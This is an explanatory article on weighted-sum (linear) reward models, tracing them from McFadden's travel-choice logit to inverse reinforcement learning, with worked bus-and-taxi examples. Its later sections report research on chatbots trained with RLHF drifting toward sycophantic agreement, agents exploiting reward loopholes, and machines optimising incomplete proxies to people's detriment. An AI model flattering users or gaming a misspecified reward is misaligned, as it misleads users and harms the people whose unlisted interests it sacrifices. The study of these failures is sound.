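# Modelling human decision preferences as weighted sums of state and action features

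## The weighted-sum model and where it came from

A weighted-sum model describes a person's preferences by multiplying each measurable property of an option by a fixed weight and adding up the results. The higher an option's total, the more likely the person is to choose it. Economists, who call the total a linear utility, have used the model since the early 1970s to predict how people will travel. AI researchers usually call it a linear reward model and use it to infer, from people's behaviour or answers to questions, what those people would want a machine to do.

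Suppose someone has to cross town and can take a bus or a taxi. The figures here are invented, but they show how the whole model works.

| | Riding (minutes) | Waiting (minutes) | Cost (dollars) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight per unit | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.50 | |
| Bus | 20 | 10 | 2 | −4.5 |
| Taxi | 12 | 4 | 6 | −4.8 |

Riding minutes, waiting minutes and dollars are the *features* of the trip, which an observer can measure without asking the traveller how they feel. A *weight* is the fixed amount that one unit of a feature adds to or subtracts from the total. All three weights are negative because the traveller in this example dislikes riding, waiting and paying. The total for the bus is −2.0 (ride) − 1.5 (wait) − 1.0 (fare) = −4.5, and the total for the taxi is −1.2 − 0.6 − 3.0 = −4.8.

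So the bus is ahead by 0.3. If people always took the option with the higher total, this person would take the bus every day of their life, and real commuters don't behave like that. The model therefore needs a second part that turns totals into probabilities. The usual choice is the *logit choice rule*: the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its weighted sum. Here e^−4.5 is about 0.01111 and e^−4.8 about 0.00823, so the chance of the bus is

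0.01111 / (0.01111 + 0.00823) ≈ 57%.

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the bus's term gives 1 / (1 + e^−0.3), so the probability depends only on the gap between the totals. If the taxi fare rises to $8, the gap grows to 1.3 and the probability of choosing the bus rises to 79%. In AI this rule is called softmax, and the two-option case is often called the Bradley–Terry model.

A total of −4.5 has no natural unit, but ratios of weights do, and economists mostly care about these ratios. Each minute of riding lowers the total by 0.10 and each dollar spent lowers it by 0.50, so this person would pay 0.10/0.50 = $0.20 to avoid a minute of riding, or $12 an hour. This ratio is the *value of time*, and for waiting it is $0.30 a minute, or $18 an hour. The *waiting multiplier* is the weight on a waiting minute divided by the weight on a riding minute. Here it is 1.5, so a minute at the stop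 is as bad as a minute and a half on the bus.

These prices let us compare the two options in money. The taxi saves 8 riding minutes, worth $1.60, and 6 waiting minutes, worth $1.80. The total time saved is worth $3.40, which is 60 cents less than the $4.00 of extra fare. At a taxi fare of $5.40, the two options would be equally attractive, and the logit rule would give each a probability of 50%.

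### The same trip, minute by minute

So far a trip has been a single lump that the traveller takes or leaves. A robot arm or a self-driving car has to act from moment to moment, so AI researchers describe behaviour as a chain of states and actions. A *state* is the situation at one moment: where the person is, what the clock reads, whether a bus is in sight. An *action* is what they do in it. The *reward function* is the rule that scores each state and action, and in a weighted-sum model it has the form

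R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a).

Here φ(s, a) is the list of feature values for action a in state s, w is the list of weights, and the dot means "multiply each feature by its weight and add the results".

The bus trip becomes 30 steps of one minute each. The person waits at the stop for the first ten, which score −0.15 each. In the next minute they board, pay $2 and start riding, which scores −0.10 for the riding and −1.00 for the fare, or −1.10. The remaining 19 minutes of riding score −0.10 each. The sum is −1.50 − 1.10 − 1.90, or −4.5 again.

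A sequence of states and actions like this one is a *trajectory*, and the amounts of each feature added up along it are its *feature totals*, here 20 riding minutes, 10 waiting minutes and 2 dollars. Because the weights stay the same from one minute to the next, scoring every minute and adding the scores gives the same result as adding up the features and applying the weights once. *Estimating Link Flows in Road Networks with Synthetic Trajectory Data Generation* (2022) uses the same arithmetic for road routes, defining the features of a path as the sum of the features of the states along it. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, the roboticists Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) instead define features directly on the whole trajectory, which allows features that no single moment has, such as the smallest gap to another car during a drive.

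Whether a feature belongs to the state or the action depends on whether the person's choice at that moment can change it. Rain at an unsheltered stop is a state feature, because the person gets wet in that minute whether they keep waiting, start walking or wave at a taxi. Choosing to wait is an action feature, because the person could have done something else in the same state. Paying is an action feature too. Riding is a borderline case, since a passenger between two stops has nothing else to do, so the state alone determines that they ride.

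A pure state feature adds the same amount to every action open to the person in that minute, so it doesn't affect the immediate comparison between them. It can affect the choice only through what happens afterwards. For example, rain favours taking a taxi because the person will then be dry in the minutes that follow.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined their reward function using features of states alone, such as whether the car has just hit another one or is in the middle lane, and noted that features of state–action pairs raise no extra difficulty. Because buses don't keep to the timetable, a *policy* (a rule for what to do in each state) can lead to many possible trajectories. Abbeel and Ng averaged the feature totals over all of them and called the result feature expectations. If a bus comes after 5 minutes on half of all days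 and after 15 on the other half, the expected waiting total is still 10 minutes and the expected score is still −4.5. Their version also multiplies features by a discount factor below 1 for each step into the future, so that distant steps count for less, but a half-hour trip doesn't need this discounting.

### From psychology to travel forecasts

The model has two separate origins, the older of which is in psychology. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone was looking for laws of how people compare stimuli, and needed to explain why the same person judges the same pair differently on different occasions. As McFadden (1976) retells the idea in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, on each occasion the person draws a scale at random from a set of possible scales and picks the option that is highest on it. If the scale values follow a bell curve around their averages, the chance of picking one option over another depends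 only on the difference between the two averages. The logit rule has the same property, with a slightly different curve.

The economist Daniel McFadden saw why this would appeal to his profession. One person whose valuations vary from day to day is mathematically equivalent to a population of people with different but stable tastes, each choosing once. Economists could accept the second description because everyone in the population maximises a fixed utility, as standard theory requires.

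Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry added a simpler formula in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that an item beats a rival is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. (The 0.01111 and 0.00823 above are such strengths.) In 1959, R. Duncan Luce extended the formula to any number of options and derived it from the axiom that the odds between two options stay the same when other options are added. The economist Gérard Debreu objected to that axiom within a year, and his objection has persisted.

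In all of these rules, each item can have its own strength that doesn't depend on its attributes. An item that nobody has yet compared with anything then has no strength, so the rules can't help a planner assess a rail line that doesn't exist yet. McFadden took the most important step for practical use in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972), where he defined an option's strength as the exponential of a weighted sum of its measured attributes. A planner can estimate the weights from choices between buses and cars, then use them to score an unbuilt train from its planned timetable and fare.

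McFadden also connected Luce's formula to Thurstone's model. Suppose each option's weighted sum gets a random extra term, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the random terms are independent and identically distributed, the logit rule follows if and only if they have a skewed distribution now usually called the Gumbel or type I extreme value distribution. (McFadden called it Weibull in his 1976 survey.) Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block had shown in 1960 that Luce's formula can be derived from some random-utility model, and McFadden identified which one under these assumptions.

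McFadden took this approach because he was dissatisfied with the planning tools of 1970. In a 2002 essay for Access Magazine, he described the "gravity model", which divided a city into zones and made the flow of travellers between two zones proportional to their sizes and inversely proportional to the travel time, much as physicists treat the pull between two bodies. Planners could use it to guess at the effect of widening a freeway, but it was of very little use for predicting the effect of rerouting a bus line. It also left out details of the survey data, such as whether a household had a car free at the hour of the trip. In 1971, McFadden proposed modelling single trips by single people, with features such as the number of blocks to the bus stop and the minutes of waiting. His team's motto was "Zones don't travel; people travel." He tried the method on Pittsburgh and then on the rail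 system that the San Francisco Bay Area was about to open.

In 1987, the economist John Rust extended McFadden's model from one-off choices to sequences of decisions in which today's choice changes tomorrow's options. His example, also about buses, was when a maintenance manager should replace an engine.

### From watching behaviour to inferring rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and it normally takes the reward function as given. The AI line of work began in 1998, when Stuart Russell asked whether the reward function could instead be inferred from observed behaviour, a problem now called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell presented the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In control engineering, Rudolf Kalman had studied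 a version of the problem for a narrow class of systems in 1964.

Ng and Russell used weighted sums of features as a convenience, to approximate the reward when there are too many states to list individually. They also found that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem the field has faced ever since.

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert giving the *demonstration* (behaviour from which a machine is to infer the weights) is trying, not necessarily successfully, to maximise some weighted sum of known features. Under this assumption, a policy's value depends only on its feature expectations, meaning its average feature totals. If a machine's feature expectations match the expert's, it does as well as the expert under whatever weights the expert has, even if nobody ever learns those weights.

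Their demonstrator had no logit-style randomness. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir added it in 2007, as did Brian Ziebart and colleagues in a more influential 2008 study of taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh. In this version, the options are whole trajectories instead of the bus and the taxi above. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies it to recorded human driving, with the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of the weighted sum of its feature totals.

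Preferences can also be learned from evidence other than demonstrations, which work poorly for some machines. Few people can steer a robot arm with many joints well enough to show what they want. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) asked users only to improve slightly on the trajectory the robot had proposed. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, asked for even less. Their users only had to say which of two trajectories they preferred, a question known as a *comparison query*. Their paper is the usual reference for learning weights this way, and it also contributed a way for the system to choose which pair to ask about next.

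Building on that work, Bıyık and Sadigh modelled the probability of an answer as 1 / (1 + exp(−w · ψ)), where ψ is the feature totals of the option the person picks minus those of the other option. For someone who picks the bus over the taxi, ψ is 8 more riding minutes, 6 more waiting minutes and 4 fewer dollars. Multiplying these differences by their weights and adding the results gives −0.8 − 0.9 + 2.0 = 0.3, which makes the probability 57%, the same as in McFadden's model.

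### One equation, two uses

The agreement goes beyond single comparisons. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the two literatures side by side and found that, after independent starts, they had arrived at the same formula for sequences of choices. The chance of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), with

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + γ × (expected value of what follows).

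The symbol γ is the discount factor. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that when γ is zero, the formula no longer depends on the future and becomes McFadden's original one. Rawat and Rust note that when economists make the reward linear in its parameters, the known functions that the parameters multiply are what the AI literature calls features.

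The bus stop example shows the effect of the extra term. Suppose that γ is 1 and the person has already waited five minutes, with the bus still five minutes away. The first five minutes are gone whichever option the person chooses. The rest of the bus trip consists of five more minutes of waiting, the ride and the fare, which total −3.75, while a taxi would still total −4.8. If the person decides again at that point and then sticks to the decision, the chance of staying with the bus is 74%, up from 57% at the start.

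Researchers in the two fields explain the randomness differently. In Rust's version, the person chooses without error, and the choice looks random only because the analyst can't see everything the person sees, such as a heavy bag or a friend on the bus. In the version that descends from Ziebart and colleagues, the analyst assumes the most random behaviour that still matches the observed feature totals, which is equivalent to assuming that the person gets a bonus for being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust make the fair point that it is not clear why anyone should want such a bonus. Since both explanations lead to the same probabilities, no record of choices in a fixed setting could tell them apart.

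The larger difference is in what people want the weights for. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes economics as an "inference culture", whose task is to understand the world, and reinforcement learning as a "control culture", whose task is to act in it. An AI researcher wants a machine to act on the weights, whereas an economist with a good set of weights can estimate what people would do under conditions that nobody has observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars very heavily for so long that there is almost no record of what Danes do when the tax is low. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what would happen under others. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and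 cut emissions.

### Why AI researchers wanted it

Abbeel and Ng used highway driving as an example. They could easily list what matters: keeping a safe distance from the car in front, staying off the kerb and well away from pedestrians, holding a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly favouring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. A reward function also needs a numerical weight for each item, so that a program can calculate how many lane changes are worth one extra car length of distance. Although both could drive, neither believed they could specify those weights with confidence.

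They noted that the goal may be easy to state in English (perhaps a driver is just maximising "personal happiness") but hard to express as a function of things a computer can measure. From their own work on robots and conversations with engineers in industry, they reported that in practice people set the weights by hand, watched what the machine did, and adjusted the numbers until the behaviour seemed right.

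A car that simply copied an expert's path would soon hit something, because the traffic is different every time. The expert's trade-offs do carry over from one day to the next, and the expert reveals them by driving. A parent similarly teaches a teenager to drive by demonstrating, without mentioning weights. In the weighted-sum model, people therefore supply the features, which they can name, and the machine infers the weights from what people do.

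Researchers kept that split when they moved from demonstrations to comparisons. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues describe the typical set-up in robotics, where engineers code the features by hand and a user's answers determine how much each feature counts for that user. This relies heavily on the engineers' list, because if the list leaves out something the user cares about, no choice of weights can add it.

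## What the model assumes and what choices can reveal about the weights

An engineer who chooses the features and infers the weights from people's choices assumes that people will trade any feature for any other, at a rate that doesn't depend on how much of each is already present. The engineer also assumes that the choices contain enough information to determine those rates. Mathematicians, economists and computer scientists have worked out what these assumptions require and what goes wrong when they fail.

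### When preferences add up

Gérard Debreu in 1960, and R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey in 1964, asked when a person's ranking of options could come from adding up a separate score for each feature. They started only from the ranking, such as which of two trips the person prefers, without any numbers for how much.

Their basic condition is *independence*, also known as single cancellation, which requires that whatever two options have in common not affect the choice between them. Suppose two trips both begin with a 5-minute wait, and a person would rather ride for 10 minutes and pay $3 than ride for 20 minutes and pay $2. They must then make the same choice when both waits last 15 minutes.

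Some people's preferences don't fit a weighted sum of separate features. Someone might wait ten more minutes to save $4 in dry weather but refuse in a downpour. No sum of separate scores for waiting, fare and rain can reproduce both choices. An analyst who notices this can often fix the model by adding a feature such as "minutes spent waiting in the rain".

Debreu showed that independence is almost enough if at least three features matter to the person, provided it holds for every group of features and the preferences have no sudden jumps. With only two features, the ranking must also satisfy a condition called *double cancellation*. Suppose the waits are 0, 5 and 10 minutes and the fares are $2, $3 and $4. If a person would pay $3 instead of $2 to cut the wait from 5 minutes to 0, and $4 instead of $3 to cut it from 10 minutes to 5, then they must also be willing to pay $4 instead of $2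 to cut it from 10 minutes to 0. A person can rank all nine combinations consistently, always preferring shorter waits and lower fares, and still accept both one-dollar increases but refuse the two-dollar one. That ranking can't be written as a score for the wait plus a score for the fare.

Luce and Tukey also needed the features to vary in fine enough steps that a change in one can exactly offset any change in another, and they needed no feature to matter infinitely more than another. No finite weight on risk can describe a traveller who would refuse any extra risk of a crash, however much time it saved.

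These theorems are about rankings, and they cannot prove that actual travellers have rankings of this kind. An experimenter can use them to decide which choices to compare. If a person's choices reliably violate double cancellation, no additive score for waits and fares can match those choices. A single violation is much weaker evidence against an additive score, because the conditions describe a fixed ranking and people answer the same question differently on different days. No finite set of choices can test the two technical conditions directly.

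### From a sum to a straight line

An additive score can be nonlinear in each feature. The tenth minute of waiting may lower the score more than the first, as long as the drop doesn't depend on the fare or the ride. The weighted-sum model is stricter, since every minute must lower the score by the same amount. For preferences without sudden jumps, the extra condition is that adding the same amounts of the features to both options never changes the choice. If the traveller from the bus-and-taxi example would pay up to $1.50 to cut a wait from 5 minutes to 0, they must also be willing to pay up to $1.50, and no more, to cut one from 30 minutes to 25.

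Many people would say that the thirtieth minute of waiting at a bus stop is worse than the first. An analyst can account for this and still use a weighted sum by changing the features.

| Waiting features and their weights | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | Cost of the 30th minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes (−0.15) | −1.5 | −3.0 | −4.5 | 0.15 |
| Minutes (−0.10) and minutes squared (−0.005) | −1.5 | −4.0 | −7.5 | 0.395 |
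| Minutes (−0.15) and "waited over ten minutes" (−0.50) | −1.5 | −3.5 | −5.0 | 0.15 |

All three rows are weighted sums, so the model is linear in its weights even where it is curved in minutes. The fitting methods require only linearity in the weights, but the analyst has to choose the shape of the curve beforehand. The ten-minute cut-off in the last row isn't a weight, so finding the best cut-off means trying several values and refitting the weights for each.

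When the trip is modelled as a series of one-minute steps, a curved feature such as the squared wait also requires the state to include how long the person has already waited. This is because the first minute adds 1 to the squared wait, while the thirtieth adds 59 (900 minus 841).

### A trip judged by its worst moment

Suppose a trip has two halves, each either calm or packed, and a passenger cares only about whether any part of it was packed. This passenger is indifferent between packed-then-calm and packed-then-packed, so in a sum over the two halves, a calm second half must score the same as a packed one. But the passenger prefers calm-then-calm to calm-then-packed, so a calm second half must also score more. No pair of scores can meet both requirements. Independence fails here because the value of the second half depends on the first.

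To fix this, the state can include the worst discomfort so far, and the model can penalize only increases in that value. If discomfort runs 2, 6, 3, 7 over four minutes, the penalties are 2, 4, 0 and 1, which add up to 7, the worst level reached. The sum over steps is then exact, but the state now describes the passenger's past as well as the bus.

A related failure occurs when the reward depends on facts the program can't observe. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) consider a program that observes a user's words and clicks but not hidden facts such as what the user believes. Two different conversations can end with the same visible message and deserve different rewards, so a reward computed from the current message alone can be wrong whatever its weights. They replace the message with a running estimate of the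 hidden state, built from the whole history. Errors in that estimate affect the features and therefore the weights, and more comparisons won't remove them.

### What stays hidden however many choices one records

Even if the model is right and the analyst has unlimited data, choices cannot reveal some facts about the weights. Economists use *identification* to mean whether data can separate the true model from rivals that fit equally well, and Rawat describes it as their field's defining challenge.

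Choices alone cannot reveal the overall size of the weights, because strong preferences with large random terms produce the same choice probabilities as mild preferences with small ones. In the bus-and-taxi example, doubling all three weights doubles the gap between the totals from 0.3 to 0.6 and raises the chance of choosing the bus from 57% to 65%. Doubling the spread of the random terms as well brings the chance back to 57%. Analysts usually fix the spread by convention and estimate the weights relative to it, which does not affect ratios such as the value of time.

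*Do Railway Commuters Exhibit Consistent Route Choice "Rationality" Across Different Contexts* (Zheng, Takayasu and Takayasu, 2026) fits a logit model to the rail commutes of about 1.2 million smartphone users a day in greater Tokyo. It then splits the weight vector into its length, which measures how predictable the choices are, and its direction, which gives the relative importance of the features. Both stayed stable throughout 2023.

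Peak-hour commuters' weights had a smaller overall length, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a sign of more exploratory, strategic behaviour. The length could also be smaller because these commuters cared about something outside the model, such as how full each train is, or because they differed more from one another. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, partly because user identities change at random every night, so nobody can follow one commuter from one day to the next.

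Choices also can't reveal a weight if its feature never differs between the options. If every bus and taxi in town charged $2, the fare would cancel out of every comparison, and riders' choices would be consistent with any weight on money. Features that always move together cause a similar problem. On a bus that covers half a kilometre a minute, a weight of −0.10 per minute and nothing per kilometre gives the same totals as −0.05 per minute and −0.10 per kilometre. Software will still return an answer if the analyst adds *regularisation*, a penalty that favours small weights, but the penalty then determines how the weight is split between time and distance. Zolnouri and Cayci's error bound for the estimated weights includes a separate term for the bias that regularisation introduces.

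#### Rewards that no behaviour can tell apart

Sequences of decisions add a subtler ambiguity, because rewards at different steps can cancel. Suppose the traveller feels a pleasure worth +1 on boarding any vehicle and a displeasure worth −1 on leaving it. Every completed trip has as many exits as boardings, so its total doesn't change. Once on board, the traveller faces the same −1 whichever way they continue, so it doesn't affect their choice. They therefore behave exactly like someone who feels nothing at either moment.

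The example is a case of *potential-based shaping*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. In the example γ is 1, and Φ is 1 on board a vehicle and 0 elsewhere. The additions along a trajectory cancel, apart from an amount that depends on where the person starts, so the ranking of their actions stays the same. 

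The penalty for leaving is essential because, without it, a reward for boarding would be maximized by getting on and off repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has an example of this kind of mistake, in which a reward function gives a small reward for being in an intermediate state on the way to a goal. The goal gives a much larger reward, but it takes so long to get back into position to collect it again that staying in the intermediate state forever gives the highest average reward.

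*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward function each kind of evidence would leave with infinite data. It allows any reward function, including ones that depend on the next state.

- Demonstrations from a person who follows a logit rule leave potential-based shaping open. They also leave open any reshuffling of reward among the possible results of an action that keeps its average the same, and reveal nothing about situations the person can never reach.
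- Demonstrations from a perfect optimiser reveal less, because any change that keeps the best actions best will fit.
- Logit-style comparisons between fragments of trajectories reveal the most. An interviewer could expose the pleasure of boarding by comparing a clip that ends just after the person boards with one that ends just before. Only the rewards of impossible transitions stay unknown.

Noisy choices are more informative than perfect ones. If a person always picks the bus, we learn only that its total is higher, but if they pick it 57% of the time, we also learn that the gap is 0.3. This requires the noise to follow the logit rule exactly and its level to be already known. Skalse and colleagues fix that level in advance, so the overall scale isn't among the ambiguities for logit choosers.

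Much of this is harmless for a machine that will act in the same setting where it learned. Shaping leaves the best actions unchanged in any setting, so it matters mainly to someone who wants to read the reward as a description of a person's feelings. Reshuffled rewards are more dangerous when the setting changes. Suppose that a bus has a 50% chance of arriving in the next minute and the average penalty for waiting that minute is 0.15. One reward function that fits might give no penalty if the bus comes and 0.30 if it doesn't, while another that fits equally well does the reverse. If the operator improves the service so that the chance becomes 90%, the average penalty is 0.03 under the first and 0.27 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the new setting's odds differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can take any average value in the new setting.

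A weighted sum of the form R(s, a) prevents that failure because the score can't depend on what happens next. A short list of features also rules out many other rivals, including the pleasure of boarding if nobody lists it. These restrictions give the analyst a unique answer, but part of it comes from the feature list rather than the choices.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The logit rule can mispredict choices even when every weight is right, because it satisfies Luce's axiom that adding options leaves the odds between two others unchanged. Economists usually call this axiom the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and it is unrelated to the independence condition for sums. Debreu objected that the axiom can't hold when one option nearly duplicates another. The usual example adds a bus that differs from an existing one only in colour.

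The bus in the running example is red, and it attracts 57% of trips against the taxi's 43%. A second company now runs blue buses on the same route with the same timetable and fare. The blue bus has the same total as the red one, −4.5, so its strength is also 0.01111. The logit rule gives each bus

0.01111 / (0.01111 + 0.01111 + 0.00823) ≈ 36.5%,

and leaves 27% for the taxi. More than a third of the taxi's customers have apparently switched because of some paint. Common sense says that the taxi should keep its 43% and the two buses should split the rest. With ten colours of bus, the rule would give the taxi only 7%.

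The error here comes from assuming that the random terms are independent, not from the weighted sum, since all three totals are correct. If a traveller has a heavy bag today, that counts against both buses, but the rule treats the effect on each bus as unrelated to the other. The *nested logit* rule keeps the same totals but lets similar options share part of their random term. If the two buses' random terms have a correlation of 0.75, the buses together take 66% of trips, and as the correlation approaches 1 their share returns to 57%.

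The same fault affects questions with only two options. If the blue bus is identical to the red one but 10 cents cheaper, the gap is 0.05 and the logit rule gives the blue bus a 51% chance of being chosen, though nearly everyone would take it. The problem is larger when analysts apply the rule to whole trajectories, because a robot arm can reach for a cup along thousands of almost identical paths and the rule counts each as a separate option.

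### When people don't choose by the rule

A wrong choice rule can also distort the estimated weights and their ratios. Suppose the traveller's true weights are −0.10 for riding and −0.15 for waiting, but one time in ten they aren't paying attention and pick at random. An analyst who doesn't know this asks them many times to choose between trips that differ only by 3 minutes of riding, then between trips that differ only by 20 minutes of waiting.

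| | True gap | Chance of the better trip | Gap the analyst infers | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes of riding | 0.3 | 56.7% | 0.27 | −0.090 |
| 20 minutes of waiting | 3.0 | 90.7% | 2.28 | −0.114 |

The lapses have little effect when the two options are almost equally likely to be chosen, but they make a large gap look much smaller. The analyst therefore infers a waiting multiplier of 1.27 instead of 1.5. More data would increase the analyst's confidence in this estimate without correcting it.

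Every inference about weights rests on some assumption about how people turn preferences into choices. An analyst who allows any choice rule at all learns nothing about the weights from those choices. A traveller who likes saving time and always picks the option they prefer will behave just like one who hates saving time and always picks the option they like less. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal the preferences of an irrational agent.

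In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) traced such an error from people's judgements to a chatbot's behaviour. Developers commonly fit a reward to people's comparisons of a chatbot's answers, often with the Bradley–Terry rule, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. If the people judging tend to favour answers that agree with a user's false belief, the fitted reward can favour agreement too. The reward here is a neural network, but the result about how training on the reward then changes the chatbot holds for any reward, including a weighted sum.

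Training multiplies the chance of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the developers optimise, then rescales the chances to add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues proved that a bad habit becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with that multiplier among the original chatbot's answers. For example, suppose that agreeable answers all score one point above corrective ones and the chatbot starts out agreeing with 20% of false claims. After training, it agrees with 40% at β = 1 and 83% at β = 3. If it almost never agreed at the start, it would still rarely agree after training at these strengths. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and the chatbot drifted towards agreement in every configuration they tried.

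### A missing feature: cold at the bus stop

Now suppose the choice rule is correct but the model omits a relevant feature. The true weights are −0.10 per minute of waiting and −0.05 per minute of standing in the cold, but every stop in town is outdoors and nobody has recorded the cold. Because waiting and cold always occur together, the fitted weight on waiting is −0.15. The model still forecasts perfectly, and the analyst could not detect the error with any amount of data from these stops.

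Then the city puts a heated shelter at the bus stop. The true total for the bus rises from −4.5 to −4.0, while the taxi stays at −4.8 because its customers still wait at the kerb. The share of trips by bus climbs to 69%, but the model still predicts 57% because none of its features has changed. If the city had used the model to decide whether to build the shelter, the estimated benefit would have been zero. The true benefit is 0.05 for each of ten minutes, or $1.00 per trip at this traveller's weight on money.

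If a few stops already had shelters, an analyst who recorded the shelters could separate the two weights. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about reward learning in general, that data from several environments can resolve ambiguities that no amount of data from one environment can. Omitting a feature that is unrelated to the listed ones does less damage. Its effect adds to the noise, which shrinks all the fitted weights together and leaves their ratios roughly unchanged.

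### Optimising without the missing feature

If a feature is missing, a machine that acts on the weights can do more harm than a forecaster who only makes some wrong predictions with them, because the machine chooses whatever actions score highest, and these may raise the score by making the missing feature worse. Abbeel and Ng showed that the loss is limited when the listed features nearly capture the true reward, but their result gives no assurance when the missing feature matters a lot.

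*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how much harm can result when a reward omits features people care about. In its model, people care about L features of the world and want more of each, but limited resources prevent them from having everything. A robot receives a reward based on fewer than L of these features and increases that reward for as long as it can. If the robot settles at a final state, every feature missing from its reward ends up at its lowest possible value. This is because, if a missing feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it, spend the freed resources on a feature in its reward, and score higher.

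Their example is a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the equally weighted sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Assuming none can fall below zero, the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20, while a system that optimises only revenue and engagement ends at about 7.1 of each and nothing of the others, for a total of 14.1. That is a loss only if true utility started above 14.1. In their simulation, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting point, whichever two features the designers chose.

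Their main theorem is about unlimited losses, and it needs two conditions.

1. For any level of utility, the states that are both affordable and at least that good must form a *compact* set. In practice this means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either unaffordable or worse than that level.
2. At least one missing feature must have a low enough floor, so that the robot can keep draining it.

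When both conditions hold, optimising any fixed incomplete reward eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided the floor is low enough. One way to satisfy the compactness condition is diminishing returns, where each extra unit of a feature adds less utility than the last relative to the resources it requires.

Reviewers questioned how far this applies to current systems and found the conditions hard to interpret, according to NeurIPS's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). The philosopher Sven Neth has since made more specific objections. His *Against Proxy Optimization* shows that compactness is in one way too weak. Suppose utility is x + y, 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20, and neither feature can go below zero. The compactness condition holds, yet a robot that starts at (2, 2) and maximises x alone ends near (4.25, 0). Utility rises from 4 to about 4.25 because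 y cannot fall below zero. If the robot started at (3, 3), utility would fall from 6 to about 4.25.

The condition is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. And it fails in what may be the most natural case for this model, a weighted sum with a straight-line budget. In that case, whether the robot does harm depends on which feature the designers left out. Neth's example has utility x + 2y and a budget of x + y ≤ 5. A robot that maximises y alone does no harm, since spending everything on y is also best for the person. If the robot maximises x instead, and y can fall as low as −b, it ends at x = 5 + b and the person's utility is 5 − b, which falls without limit as b grows.

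Neth's replacement condition, *Actual Balance*, is easier to check against a real case. It requires that some missing feature is above its floor today, and that every achievable world with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. If so, maximising the incomplete reward must eventually leave people worse off than they are now. The condition needs only a ranking of worlds, not numerical utilities. An academic department that rewards staff for the number of papers they publish satisfies it if no quantity of papers could make up for the papers being as trivial as possible.

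Even with a complete list of features, the danger remains because the weights can still be wrong. Cross and colleagues let the machine's reward rise with every feature people care about and differ from people's preferences only in the trade-offs. Any point on the frontier, where no feature can improve without another getting worse, then maximises some such reward. In their example, a restaurant's purchasing agent is rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but still gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

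The size of the loss depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose a person has utility 2a + b and a machine has the weights swapped, a + 2b. If a and b must share a budget of 10, the machine spends everything on b and the person gets 10 out of a possible 20. If instead a² + b² can be at most 100, the machine picks a mixture and the person gets 17.9 out of a possible 22.4. Cross and colleagues are clear that they have proved only that disastrous rewards exist, and they leave open how often a training process would produce one.

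In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how many bits of information about what people want a designer would have to supply before a very capable machine could safely maximise the resulting reward. Under their conditions, the number is impractically large. However, their basic theorem assumes that learning the worth of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. If preferences really are a weighted sum, this assumption fails, because a few weights fix the worth of every outcome. They extended the result to groups of similar outcomes with the same worth, but not to rewards with a few shared weights. The theorem is therefore relevant when someone uses a weighted sum to stand in for values that have no such simple structure. They also proved that even a reward carrying very little information can improve on doing nothing, as long as the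 machine optimises it only gently.

The proposed remedies all limit how far or how long a machine pursues one fixed reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people keep updating the list of features in the reward, always including those that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. They show that small steps then help if the machine wastes nothing. Neth replies that this requires measuring every feature, and that people used a short list because the features are hard to measure. He makes the more modest suggestion that people stop the machine when things seem to be getting worse and write a better list.

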